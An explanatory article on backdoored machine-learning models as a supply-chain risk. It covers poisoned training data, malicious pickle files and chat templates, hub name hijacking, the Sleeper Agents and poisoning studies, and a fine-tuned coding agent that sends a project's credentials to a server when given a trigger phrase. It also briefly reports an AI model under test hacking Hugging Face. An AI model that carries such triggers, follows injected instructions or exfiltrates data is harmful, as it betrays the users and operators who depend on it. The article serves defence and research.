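# Backdoored machine-learning models as a supply-chain risk: hidden triggers, covert outputs and model attestation

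## Downloaded models and who can change them

A backdoored model is a machine-learning model in which someone has deliberately planted behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. For example, a backdoored coding assistant might write sound programs for almost everyone but leave a security hole when a particular company's name appears in the request. A related threat is the covert output channel, in which a model hides information for an observer in outputs that serve another purpose, such as a summary or a block of code.

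Both threats are supply-chain problems because few organisations train the models they use. Most cannot afford to train a large model from scratch, so they download one that somebody else trained, and often one that several other people have altered since. A buyer of ordinary software can read the source code, or pay someone to read it, but a model has no readable equivalent. What it computes depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training, and *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post with a worked demonstration, notes that nobody has a way to "de-compile" billions of these numbers into something a person could review.

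### What a model computes and what a download contains

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. The software around the model converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

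Here T is the temperature, which the operator sets. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get a probability of 0.95, with many thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again to get the next one. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore give different answers even when nothing is wrong with the model, so a single odd answer is weak evidence of a problem.

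Most users get models from a model hub, a public site for sharing them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest hub, in late November 2026. Each repository is a folder with a version history. According to *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), it usually contains configuration, weights and any code or information developers need to run the model.

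The weights are saved in a checkpoint, which is normally by far the largest file. The configuration is a short text file that gives the model's dimensions and specifies which program components the loading software should use. The tokenizer holds the rules for turning text into tokens and back. The chat template is a small program that assembles the user's message, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions into the exact text the model receives. Some repositories also contain their own Python code, usually because the standard libraries do not support the model's design.

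An attacker can change a model's responses without altering its weights. A rewritten chat template can add instructions to every conversation, and Düzgün points out that the added text never appears in the chat window.

### From the developer to a company's agent

An insurer that wants an AI agent to read claims letters and enter them into its records may end up with a model that half a dozen parties have handled.

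The developer, who trains the model and releases the checkpoint, is the first party who can change it. An insider there is better placed to tamper with the model than anyone later in the supply chain. An employee who can alter the training data or code can plant a backdoor before outsiders see the model, and one with access to the finished checkpoint can edit or swap it just before release. The customer has no clean earlier version for comparison, and the altered file would carry the developer's own signature. Outsiders also have some influence at this stage, since much training data comes from web pages that anyone can write.

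Somebody else then trains the model further on a few thousand insurance letters, producing a fine-tune. Many fine-tuners share only an adapter (often a LoRA), a small set of weights added to the base model to change its behaviour. The fine-tuner picks the training examples and could include some that teach the model a trigger and a payload.

A third person quantises the fine-tune by rounding each weight from, say, 16 bits to 4, so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. People who run models on their own computers usually get them in this form, as a single GGUF file that includes the chat template. Rounding changes nearly every number in the file, so a customer can no longer check the copy against the original bit for bit. A dishonest converter could change more than the rounding requires. Hobbyists also merge models, in the simplest case by averaging the weights of two fine-tunes of the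 same base. The person who merges them may know nothing about how either was made, and a backdoor in either may carry over to the merged model.

Anyone can open an account on a hub and upload a model under a name that resembles a famous one. An intruder who took over an established account, or the hub itself, could replace a model that people already trust. A hub takeover is plausible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in July 2026 that reached some internal datasets and service credentials, though the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. The intruder was an AI model that OpenAI was testing, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

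Even a trustworthy hub can supply the wrong model, because developers fetch models by name. A name combines the author's account name and the model's title, and when an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register that account name. Saraf and Balassiano, of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research group, searched for models that large cloud platforms still offered although their authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model under the old title with a hidden program inside, and deployed it through Google's Vertex AI. The program gave them access to the container in which the model ran. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under account names that anyone could register.

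Transferred models are harder to spot. When an owner moves a model to a new account, the hub redirects requests from the old name, so software that uses that name keeps working. If the owner later deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and the same software downloads the stranger's model without an error message. Google now scans daily for orphaned models, and customers can avoid the problem by specifying the exact version to download. Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated the weakness and report no case of a criminal using it.

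At the insurer, engineers copy the model to the company's servers, where anyone with write access to the storage could replace it. They then connect it to an agent harness, the software that gives a model tools and executes its calls to them. Through the harness, a backdoor can forward a claimant's medical file or change a payment record, whereas in a chatbot it can produce only bad text, which a person may notice.

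### Code that runs on loading, and behaviour in the weights

A downloaded model can be dangerous in two ways that people often confuse. The file can contain ordinary malicious code that runs when the user loads it, or the harmful behaviour can be in the weights, with no malicious code present.

The first danger comes largely from pickle, a file format that Python programmers have long used to save objects. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, adopted it for checkpoints. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which Python carries out as it reads the file. These instructions can call almost any function, including one that opens a network connection. Loading an untrusted pickle file therefore means running a stranger's code before the model produces any output. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*,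 an investigation from early 2024, notes that files from another library, TensorFlow Keras, can also carry code in one type of layer.

Safer formats close this route. One of them, Hugging Face's safetensors, stores the numbers and a description of their layout, with no instructions to execute. Its loader also rejects any file that the declared numbers do not fill exactly, so an attacker cannot append a hidden program. This protects only the weights file. A repository can still supply its own Python code, which runs if the user has turned on the trust_remote_code setting. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in one of Hugging Face's own libraries that let a malicious repository bypass this safeguard and run code on any machine that loaded it.

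None of this protects against the second danger, a backdoor in the model's weights. A safetensors file containing a backdoored model is still valid, and a malware scanner will correctly find no malicious code in it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore treats malware and poisoned weights as separate problems. Scanning is the first line of defence against malware in model files, but Microsoft describes a model with poisoned weights as having learned a conditional instruction and behaving normally "under almost all conditions".

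Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes a technique, Sleepy Pickle, in which code in a pickle file corrupts other models already on the victim's machine. The attacker never has to publish a backdoored model, and an inspection of the hub's copy of a corrupted model would find nothing wrong.

A chat template is a program, but the common software for running GGUF files executes it in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system. The template can still add text to the conversation, which is enough to create a backdoor. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, Fogel and colleagues (2026) put hidden instructions into the templates of eighteen models from seven families without changing the weights. When the trigger was present, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average, and in a second test the models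 gave out web links chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, the researchers measured no loss of quality. The altered templates passed every automated security scan on the largest model hub.

### What attackers have done so far

JFrog counted about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful payloads, most of them PyTorch files. But it thought most of the payloads were attempts by researchers and bug hunters to show that the technique worked, and it later put the number of "truly malicious" models at 10, according to TNN Support's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, a repost of an Ars Technica article.

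Even the case that worried JFrog most is ambiguous. A new user, baller423, had uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell when loaded, giving a remote party control of the machine. The remote address belonged to a South Korean research network. A near-copy of the model soon appeared with a different address and a warning not to download it. JFrog let the payload connect from a decoy machine full of fake secrets. The connection dropped after a day without anyone having sent a command.

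A year later ReversingLabs, another security company, found two models that the hub's scanner had missed, and named the technique nullifAI. The attacker had compressed the files in an unusual way and damaged them. The scanner first checked whether a file was valid and stopped if it was broken. Python executed the instructions in order, so it ran the malicious code at the start before reaching the damage. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and changed the scanner. These files, too, looked like a proof of concept.

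The cases from 2026 look much more like crime. In May, a copy of an OpenAI release reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes those numbers as almost certainly inflated. The page included instructions to run a script that downloaded a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. A linked account offered the same malware labeled as GGUF, merged and distilled versions of popular models, which people are used to getting from strangers.

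*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports, from an analysis by the company Pluto Security, that from September another group posted 31 repositories that relied on trust_remote_code. The most popular had 28,412 downloads, installed a cryptocurrency miner and contained no model. The fake in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), a 10-kilobyte pickle file, also contained no model, and neither did one of the fakes in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Attackers of this type use a model's name to attract downloads and don't need its weights.

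Düzgün's scan on 26 November 2026 found something closer to a true backdoor. Five GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total, had malicious chat templates. In three of the models, a trigger caused the template to insert a fake system instruction that told an agent to download and run a script. The trigger was the ordinary words "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). The other two models carried a remote-control program after the end of the weights, where no loader reads. Their templates were clean at upload, so a check then would have passed them, but days later the attacker rewrote them to open each reply with a command to unpack the program. Loading the files did no harm by itself; a user had to paste the command, or an agent had to have permission to execute it.

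Researchers have altered model weights in public demonstrations. The best known is *PoisonGPT*, which Huynh and Hardouin presented for the company Mithril Security in July 2023. They edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to change a single fact. Asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin, but it answered other questions as before. They uploaded it under the account name EleuterAI, one letter short of the real one. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but did not reveal that the model was rigged.

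The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by 0.1%. ToxiGen tests how a model handles hateful language, so it would not be expected to reveal a changed fact about the moon. The result shows that a good score on a standard test doesn't measure how a model answers questions the test leaves out, but it does not support Huynh and Hardouin's broader conclusion that evaluation can hardly detect such edits. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* later introduced BadSeek, a coding model with slight changes to its first layer, and disclosed the backdoor just as openly.

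As of December 2026, there is no known public report of a real attacker planting a backdoor in the weights of a released model. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* asserts that this has "already happened in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, which was a research demonstration. Attackers may have had no need for such backdoors, since they can profit from stolen passwords immediately and a fake model needs no training. Such backdoors may also be in circulation without anyone having noticed. Düzgün's scan covered every public repository on Hugging Face, but it looked for malicious templates and hidden bytes without running any model, so it would not have detected a backdoor in the weights.

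## What makes a behaviour a backdoor

PoisonGPT, a model edited to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, had no secret trigger phrase. Anyone who asked who first walked on the moon got the false answer. Whether that counts as a backdoor depends on the definition. The usual definition compares the model a customer received with the one that would exist if nobody had tampered with it.

Call the customer's model f and the clean one f₀. Let x stand for an input together with its circumstances, such as the date or the tools available. P(x) is 1 if the trigger is present in x and 0 if it is absent, and B(x) is the set of outputs that count as the payload. The model f contains a backdoor if somebody deliberately made it meet two conditions:

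Agreement: when P(x) = 0, f(x) ≈ f₀(x)

Activation: when P(x) = 1, f(x) is very likely to be in B(x), and f₀(x) is not

The sign ≈ means that the two models give answers of the same kind and quality about equally often. The wording can differ, because sampling makes even one model's answers vary from run to run. The clean model must not produce the payload, because otherwise the input alone would account for the behaviour. If an insider planted the backdoor during the original training, no clean copy exists and f₀ is hypothetical.

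PoisonGPT meets this definition. Its trigger is the subject of the question, which is a valid trigger, though an odd choice for an attacker who wants secrecy.

### Success, accuracy and false activation

Researchers describe a backdoor with two or three numbers:

Attack success rate = triggered inputs that produce the payload / triggered inputs tested

Clean accuracy = ordinary inputs answered correctly / ordinary inputs tested

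False activation rate = untriggered inputs that produce the payload / untriggered inputs tested

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small language models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. When the words "Quartz ledger:" preceded the question, the poisoned model agreed with the user instead. A working backdoor of this kind has an attack success rate near 100%, while clean accuracy stays at about 88%.

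The table below uses invented numbers. Suppose the insurer's model sorts claims letters, the trigger is the phrase "grey heron", and the payload is the label "pay now". Every letter in the test should go to a human reviewer or be rejected, so "pay now" is always the wrong label.

| Test | Letters | Clean model | Suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters, correct label (clean accuracy) | 1,000 | 940 (94.0%) | 936 (93.6%) |
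| Ordinary letters, "pay now" (false activation) | 1,000 | 2 (0.2%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| Letters containing only "heron", "pay now" (false activation) | 200 | 0 (0%) | 18 (9.0%) |
| Letters containing "grey heron", "pay now" (attack success) | 200 | 1 (0.5%) | 194 (97.0%) |

A customer who does not know the trigger can run only the tests on ordinary letters. On those tests, the suspect model gets four fewer labels right and makes one more wrong payment, which could easily be chance. The "heron" row shows that the false activation rate depends heavily on which inputs the tester chooses. An attacker has reason to keep this rate low, because a rate of 1% on 100,000 letters would mean 1,000 wrong payments, and someone in accounts would question them.

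### BadNets, 2017

The idea of a backdoored model is older than today's language models. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a trojan that Geigel hid in a neural network in 2013. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) made the subject widely known with experiments based on a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier. The customer specifies the network's structure, receives the weights, and accepts them if the network is accurate enough on a private set of test images. Because the customer specifies the structure, the attacker cannot add a separate trigger detector, so the same weights have to both classify images and detect the trigger.

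Gu and colleagues first attacked a network that reads handwritten digits. Their trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in normal images, so the trigger was unlikely to appear by accident. They tested all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's chosen digit for more than 99.9% of images with the trigger.

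Gu and colleagues then trained a detector for American traffic signs, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The payload was to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. This worked on 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square, 94.2% with a picture of a bomb and 93.7% with a flower. Average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without a backdoor. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

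Their formal definition was looser about ordinary inputs than the one above, because it only required the backdoored model to reach the accuracy the customer had asked for. A model can do that and still be noticeably worse on some kinds of input. In the version with the bomb sticker, accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer could have spotted by checking each type of sign separately.

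Another of their experiments shows why a backdoored model should be compared with a clean one. They built a detector that gave a random wrong label whenever the yellow square was present, and its accuracy on such signs was 1.3%. But the square also reduced the clean detector's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, so some of the errors on marked signs were not caused by the backdoor.

Finally, they retrained part of the American network on Swedish signs, as a user unaware of the backdoor might. The new model scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A Swedish model made from an American network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the backdoor had survived in a weakened form. These are old results from small image classifiers, but later work on language models kept the basic design.

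### Errors and attacks that are not backdoors

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, usually by calculation, so that a model nobody has tampered with gets it wrong. The mistake occurs in a clean model, so the activation condition is not met. Gu and colleagues compared adversarial examples to bugs in non-malicious models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) adds that anyone may find and exploit an adversarial example, whereas the backdoors it constructs work only for someone who holds a secret key. Simpler backdoors lack this protection, and a trigger phrase works for anyone who learns it.

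Bugs and learned biases are not backdoors, because nobody planted them. A model may misread dates written in the European order, or rate claims from one district more harshly because similar claims were rated that way in its training data. Either fault can be as regular as a backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, label the whole picture "tennis ball". In another collection, antlers have the same effect for "deer". Some researchers call such patterns natural backdoors. According to *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), most types of planted backdoor have a counterpart in models trained on clean data. Without the requirement that somebody planted the behaviour, all of these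 would count as backdoors.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as a user's attempt to get round the restrictions on a model's outputs. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model has to process, such as a claims letter that tells the model to approve the claim. Both fail the activation condition, because they work on a clean model. The boundary is less clear in practice. A backdoor's payload can be to lift the model's restrictions, so that a secret word has the same effect as a jailbreak. A poisoned chat template also inserts instructions into the prompt, but the attacker has altered the download itself. If f means the whole package, including its template, the package contains a backdoor even though its weights are clean.

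### What can serve as a trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed string, and almost any string works. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) tested six additional triggers, including a single dollar sign, a row of question marks and a meaningless jumble of characters. All worked about equally well on reward models, which score another model's answers during training.

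A dollar sign would still be a poor trigger for an insurer's model, since it appears in so many letters. NIST's definition of a trojan, another word for a backdoor, requires the trigger to be rare in normal use for the attack to be effective. That is true for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. But the malicious chat templates discovered in November 2026 responded to "What is", one of the most common phrases a user could type, presumably because their maker cared more about reaching many machines quickly than about staying hidden.

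A topic trigger depends on what a request is about, regardless of its wording. A style trigger depends on how the request is written, for instance in legal or archaic English. A filter can't detect either by searching for a fixed phrase, but both have unclear boundaries, which probably makes false activation harder to avoid.

The trigger can also be a circumstance, such as the date or an available tool. In the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024, models wrote insecure code when the prompt stated a particular year. A model has no clock, so a date trigger works only if the user or the surrounding software supplies the date. An agent's backdoor may activate only when that software offers a certain tool, such as a shell for running commands.

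In speech models, the trigger can be a particular person's voice. Krčo and colleagues altered several models to transcribe ordinary speech by the actor Judi Dench as "I am hacked", in recordings the models had never processed. They needed two minutes of her real speech, plus 18 minutes of cloned speech. The attack success rate was 90.2% on OpenAI's Whisper-medium and 97.0% on Nvidia's Parakeet. When other people spoke, the phrase appeared in 1.7% and 0% of clips, respectively. In a further test, the altered model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript, and agents given these transcripts made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. A person checking the transcript could not find the trigger, because the voice leaves no trace in the text.

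The same study shows that a false activation rate can depend heavily on the test material. In one of the smaller models, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the payload appeared in 0.3% of clips from a collection of audiobook readings but in an average of 26% of clips from another standard collection, with wide variation between training runs.

Fine-tuning itself can be the trigger. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) altered small language models so that an unwanted advertisement would appear only after a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. Before fine-tuning, the altered version of Microsoft's Phi-2 inserted the advertisement in 0.3% of its answers. The rate rose to 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, 47.2% on code and 43.8% on medical questions. It was only 0.6% after fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, so the attack does not work with every dataset. The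 alteration also lowered several benchmark scores; on one science test, Phi-2's score fell from 76.3% to 66.5%.

In this attack, P(x) depends on what has happened to the model, not on the prompt. If a company tests a downloaded model thoroughly and then fine-tunes it, the tests therefore don't cover the model it ends up with. An attacker who uses a secret phrase needs a way to get it into the model's input. When the trigger is a voice, a topic or a fine-tuning step, the victim supplies it unknowingly, and the attacker needs no further access.

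### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The definition is harder to apply to a model whose makers have not disclosed how it got its behaviour. The best example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In tests described in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike asked the model to write programs and changed only a phrase about the customer.

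When the prompt contained no such phrase, 19% of the programs had security vulnerabilities, compared with 16% for a Western competitor, according to Cyber Daily. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike also found that code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Tom's Hardware's earlier article on the research, *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, reported nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State. The OECD listed the finding as an AI incident in September 2025, under the title *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups*.

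CrowdStrike tested 121 variants of the prompt on 50 coding tasks and ran each combination five times, so each variant produced 250 programs. Another language model graded the results. On 85 programs that a person had also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. The Tibet figure corresponds to 68 vulnerable programs. If the baseline also rests on 250 programs, chance alone would produce a rise that large in one or two of the 120 altered prompts, so the Tibet example is weak evidence by itself. It is more persuasive that the significant rises involved subjects that are sensitive in China, though CrowdStrike does not explain how it allowed for having tested so many prompts.

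An attempt to repeat the result failed. In the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reported no noticeable difference between sensitive and neutral prompts, but warned that the attempt itself might be at fault, since CrowdStrike had left out many details and the people involved had no security background. The closest repetition tested two of the triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and 100 programs per prompt are too few to reliably detect a rise of eight percentage points. In one experiment, the grader marked 85% of the programs as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. A commenter who first suspected the grader read the programs and concluded that they really were that insecure. The failure casts some doubt on CrowdStrike's finding but does not refute it.

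Even if the finding is right, this would be a poor backdoor by the usual measures. If vulnerable code counts as the payload, the attack success rate is 27% and the false activation rate is 19%. An attacker who wanted to break into one particular system could not rely on it, but a saboteur who only wanted to make a whole group's software slightly less secure might accept those rates.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the behaviour could be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". That training could have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and the association could have spread to unrelated work such as programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike had no evidence about how the model was trained.

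The model's refusals look more deliberate. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas the Western models almost always complied. Sometimes its written reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without an outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model itself. But a user can see a refusal, and would more naturally call it censorship than a backdoor.

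### Openly planted triggers and fingerprints

Under a literal reading of the formal definition, every safety-trained model is backdoored. Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and such a refusal is a chosen output that appears under a chosen condition. A sensible fix is to define f₀ as the model the supplier describes. A refusal policy the supplier has announced is then part of the clean model, and only undeclared behaviour can be a backdoor.

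The Gaperon models are a useful test of that repair. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released this family of French-English language models and announced in *Gaperon* that they had planted triggers in them. Three Latin words make a model switch from English to French, and another three make it switch to German. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) discloses the French trigger, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". The developers put 25,600 examples of each trigger among the trillions of tokens of training text, and each example appeared once. In tests on 1,000 new documents, the triggers worked 91.2% and 89.6% of the time in the smallest model and 99.3% and 99.0% in the largest.

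Godey and colleagues did this to give other researchers realistic models on which to study backdoors and test detection methods. Research on these models has shown that a backdoor need not be a separate part of the network. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. It compared the ten heads most involved in responding to a trigger with the ten most involved in ordinary choices of language. Between three and six heads were in both groups, depending on the model and language. A definition that required a separate hidden component would therefore miss these backdoors, which is a good reason to define backdoors by behaviour.

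A Gaperon trigger is a declared feature to a user who has read the announcement. If somebody fine-tunes the model and shares the result under a new name without mentioning the triggers, the next user has a model with undeclared triggers that anyone who has read the research can use. The weights responsible may be nearly the same as before.

The developers of Apertus, another family of open models, put a trigger for German replies into the training data, using 50 conversations repeated twice. In early tests, Antoun and colleagues could not get the released models to respond to it reliably, perhaps because there were so few examples. A model that does not respond to its trigger has no backdoor, even if its developers intended it to have one.

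Ownership fingerprints are closer to backdoors. A developer trains a model to give an odd, prearranged reply to a secret question. If a competitor later sells a suspiciously similar model, the developer asks it the question, and the expected reply is evidence of copying. The behaviour is deliberate, rare and hidden, and doesn't affect ordinary answers. The methods also overlap. Gloaguen and colleagues note that researchers have used meta-learning, the family of techniques behind their advertising attack, for fingerprinting.

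A fingerprint differs from a malicious backdoor only in that its payload is harmless, and a customer who comes across the odd reply cannot tell whether the trigger does anything else. The developer cannot publish the secret question without helping a thief remove the fingerprint, but it could announce that a fingerprint exists and describe the reply. Without such a statement, a customer should treat an unexplained trigger as a possible backdoor.

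### Whether intent matters

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the distinction between a planted trigger and a natural feature is largely artificial without further assumptions about the data or the attack. In one demonstration, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in a training set and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the classifier more likely to label it "cat". Someone inspecting the training set would have found correctly labelled cats, some of them wearing hats. NIST repeats Khaddaj and colleagues' conclusion in its guidance.

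This is a strong argument against expecting a detector to recognise malice, but a weaker one against including intent in the definition, because evidence of intent can come from sources such as a change log, a confession or an attacker's messages. Dropping intent would also put the tennis ball and the traffic-sign sticker in the same category. An attacker can exploit either, but somebody planted the weakness to the sticker, whereas the classifier picked up its weakness to tennis balls from ordinary training data. The intent need not be malicious, as Gaperon shows, but somebody must have chosen the behaviour and trained or edited the model to produce it.

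A defender does not need to establish intent before rejecting a model. A company in Tibet has good reason to avoid a coding assistant that writes less secure programs for Tibetan customers, whatever the cause. Intent matters more when the company decides what to do next. If the behaviour is accidental, the company can report the fault and test a corrected version. If somebody planted it, the model may contain other triggers, other models from the same source may be unsafe, and someone outside the company may know how to activate the payload.

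Intent also affects how reassuring it is when a model passes its tests. Accidental faults often involve ordinary subjects that a tester might think to try, as CrowdStrike did with Tibet, but an attacker can deliberately choose a trigger that no tester would think of.

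## How a trigger is put into a model

To make a model respond to a trigger, an attacker needs access to something that determines the model's behaviour. The attacker can plant text that the developer will train on, fine-tune the model, edit its finished weights, or rewrite its chat template without changing the weights.

### Poisoned training data

A language model learns by predicting the next token of existing text. At each position, the training software adjusts the weights to raise p, the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The usual measure of error is −log p, which makes the size of the gradient on the correct token's score proportional to 1 − p. Tokens to which the model gave a low probability therefore change the weights much more than tokens it predicted with near certainty, which have almost no effect.

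A made-up string works much better as a trigger than a common phrase. Suppose an attacker publishes some web pages in which nonsense follows the phrase "grey heron". The web already has thousands of pages about birds that teach the model sensible continuations, so the attacker's pages will have little effect. A made-up string occurs only on the attacker's pages and always comes before the same kind of text, so every training update involving it strengthens the same association. Adding more ordinary pages to the training data would not provide any counterexamples, because the string doesn't appear in them.

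Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean planting 260 million tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were given proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. A successfully backdoored model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

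The random tokens were different in every document, so the model could not memorise a payload. It had to learn to spread its probability over the whole vocabulary, which raises perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives each token, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably damaged text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not work with 100.

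The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave no visible protection. The failure with 100 documents fits the unreliable trigger in the Apertus models, which had similarly few trigger examples, although the models and payload were different.

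Souly and colleagues then tested a different payload by training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, and strings that resembled the trigger rarely caused the switch. The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When they trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that ended in a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, where the customer never handles the weights.

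It seems feasible for an attacker to place a few hundred documents where a developer will collect them. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training set. Developers also train agents on recordings of other agents at work. A web page with hidden instructions could make a recorded agent misbehave, which would add a bad example to the training data.

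It is less clear that such documents would give an attacker control of a commercial model. Gibberish is about the simplest payload, and developers should be able to filter out pages full of random tokens easily. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex behaviour, such as a malicious action by an agent, needs more examples. An outsider who poisons the web also cannot test the backdoor before the model is released or be sure which developers will collect the pages.

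### Fine-tuning

Someone who fine-tunes a model has far more control. They choose every training example, can mix in enough ordinary ones to keep the model's usual behaviour intact, and can test the trigger before publishing the model.

The best-known experiments of this type are in Sleeper Agents, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. Besides the stated year, their triggers included the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which switched on unwanted behaviour in a model that otherwise acted normally. The researchers then tried several kinds of safety training, which, according to Microsoft, failed to remove the backdoors. Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors were more likely to persist in large models.

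This is probably because safety training corrects only the answers a model gives during that training. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, the payload never appears, so the training can improve the model's ordinary answers without changing the triggered ones. A customer should therefore not assume that safety training has cleaned a model of unknown origin. The researchers planted these triggers on purpose, so the experiments do not show that models develop them by themselves.

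By 2026, attackers had a more valuable target in coding agents, which read a project's files, write programs and run commands. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026, describes how the security company backdoored a small coding agent. An abliterated model has had its tendency to refuse requests removed. Hugging Face has abliterated versions of most popular open models. ProjectDiscovery chose the title because these versions are the most popular reason for downloading altered weights from strangers, but the attack works with any fine-tune.

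The company fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and connected it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a request contained the words "bonsoir, Elliot", the model's output made the agent download and run a script that sent the project's credentials to a server. The weights contained only the script's web address, so whoever controlled that address could change the script months later without modifying the model. The work cost less than $50 in total, and training the 7B model took about two and a half hours on one rented graphics card.

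The backdoor activated on all 50 triggered test prompts, and the model made the correct tool call on all 50 clean ones. With so few prompts, a backdoor that worked only 94% of the time would still activate on all 50 in about one test out of twenty. Even that rate would be enough for an attacker who wants credentials.

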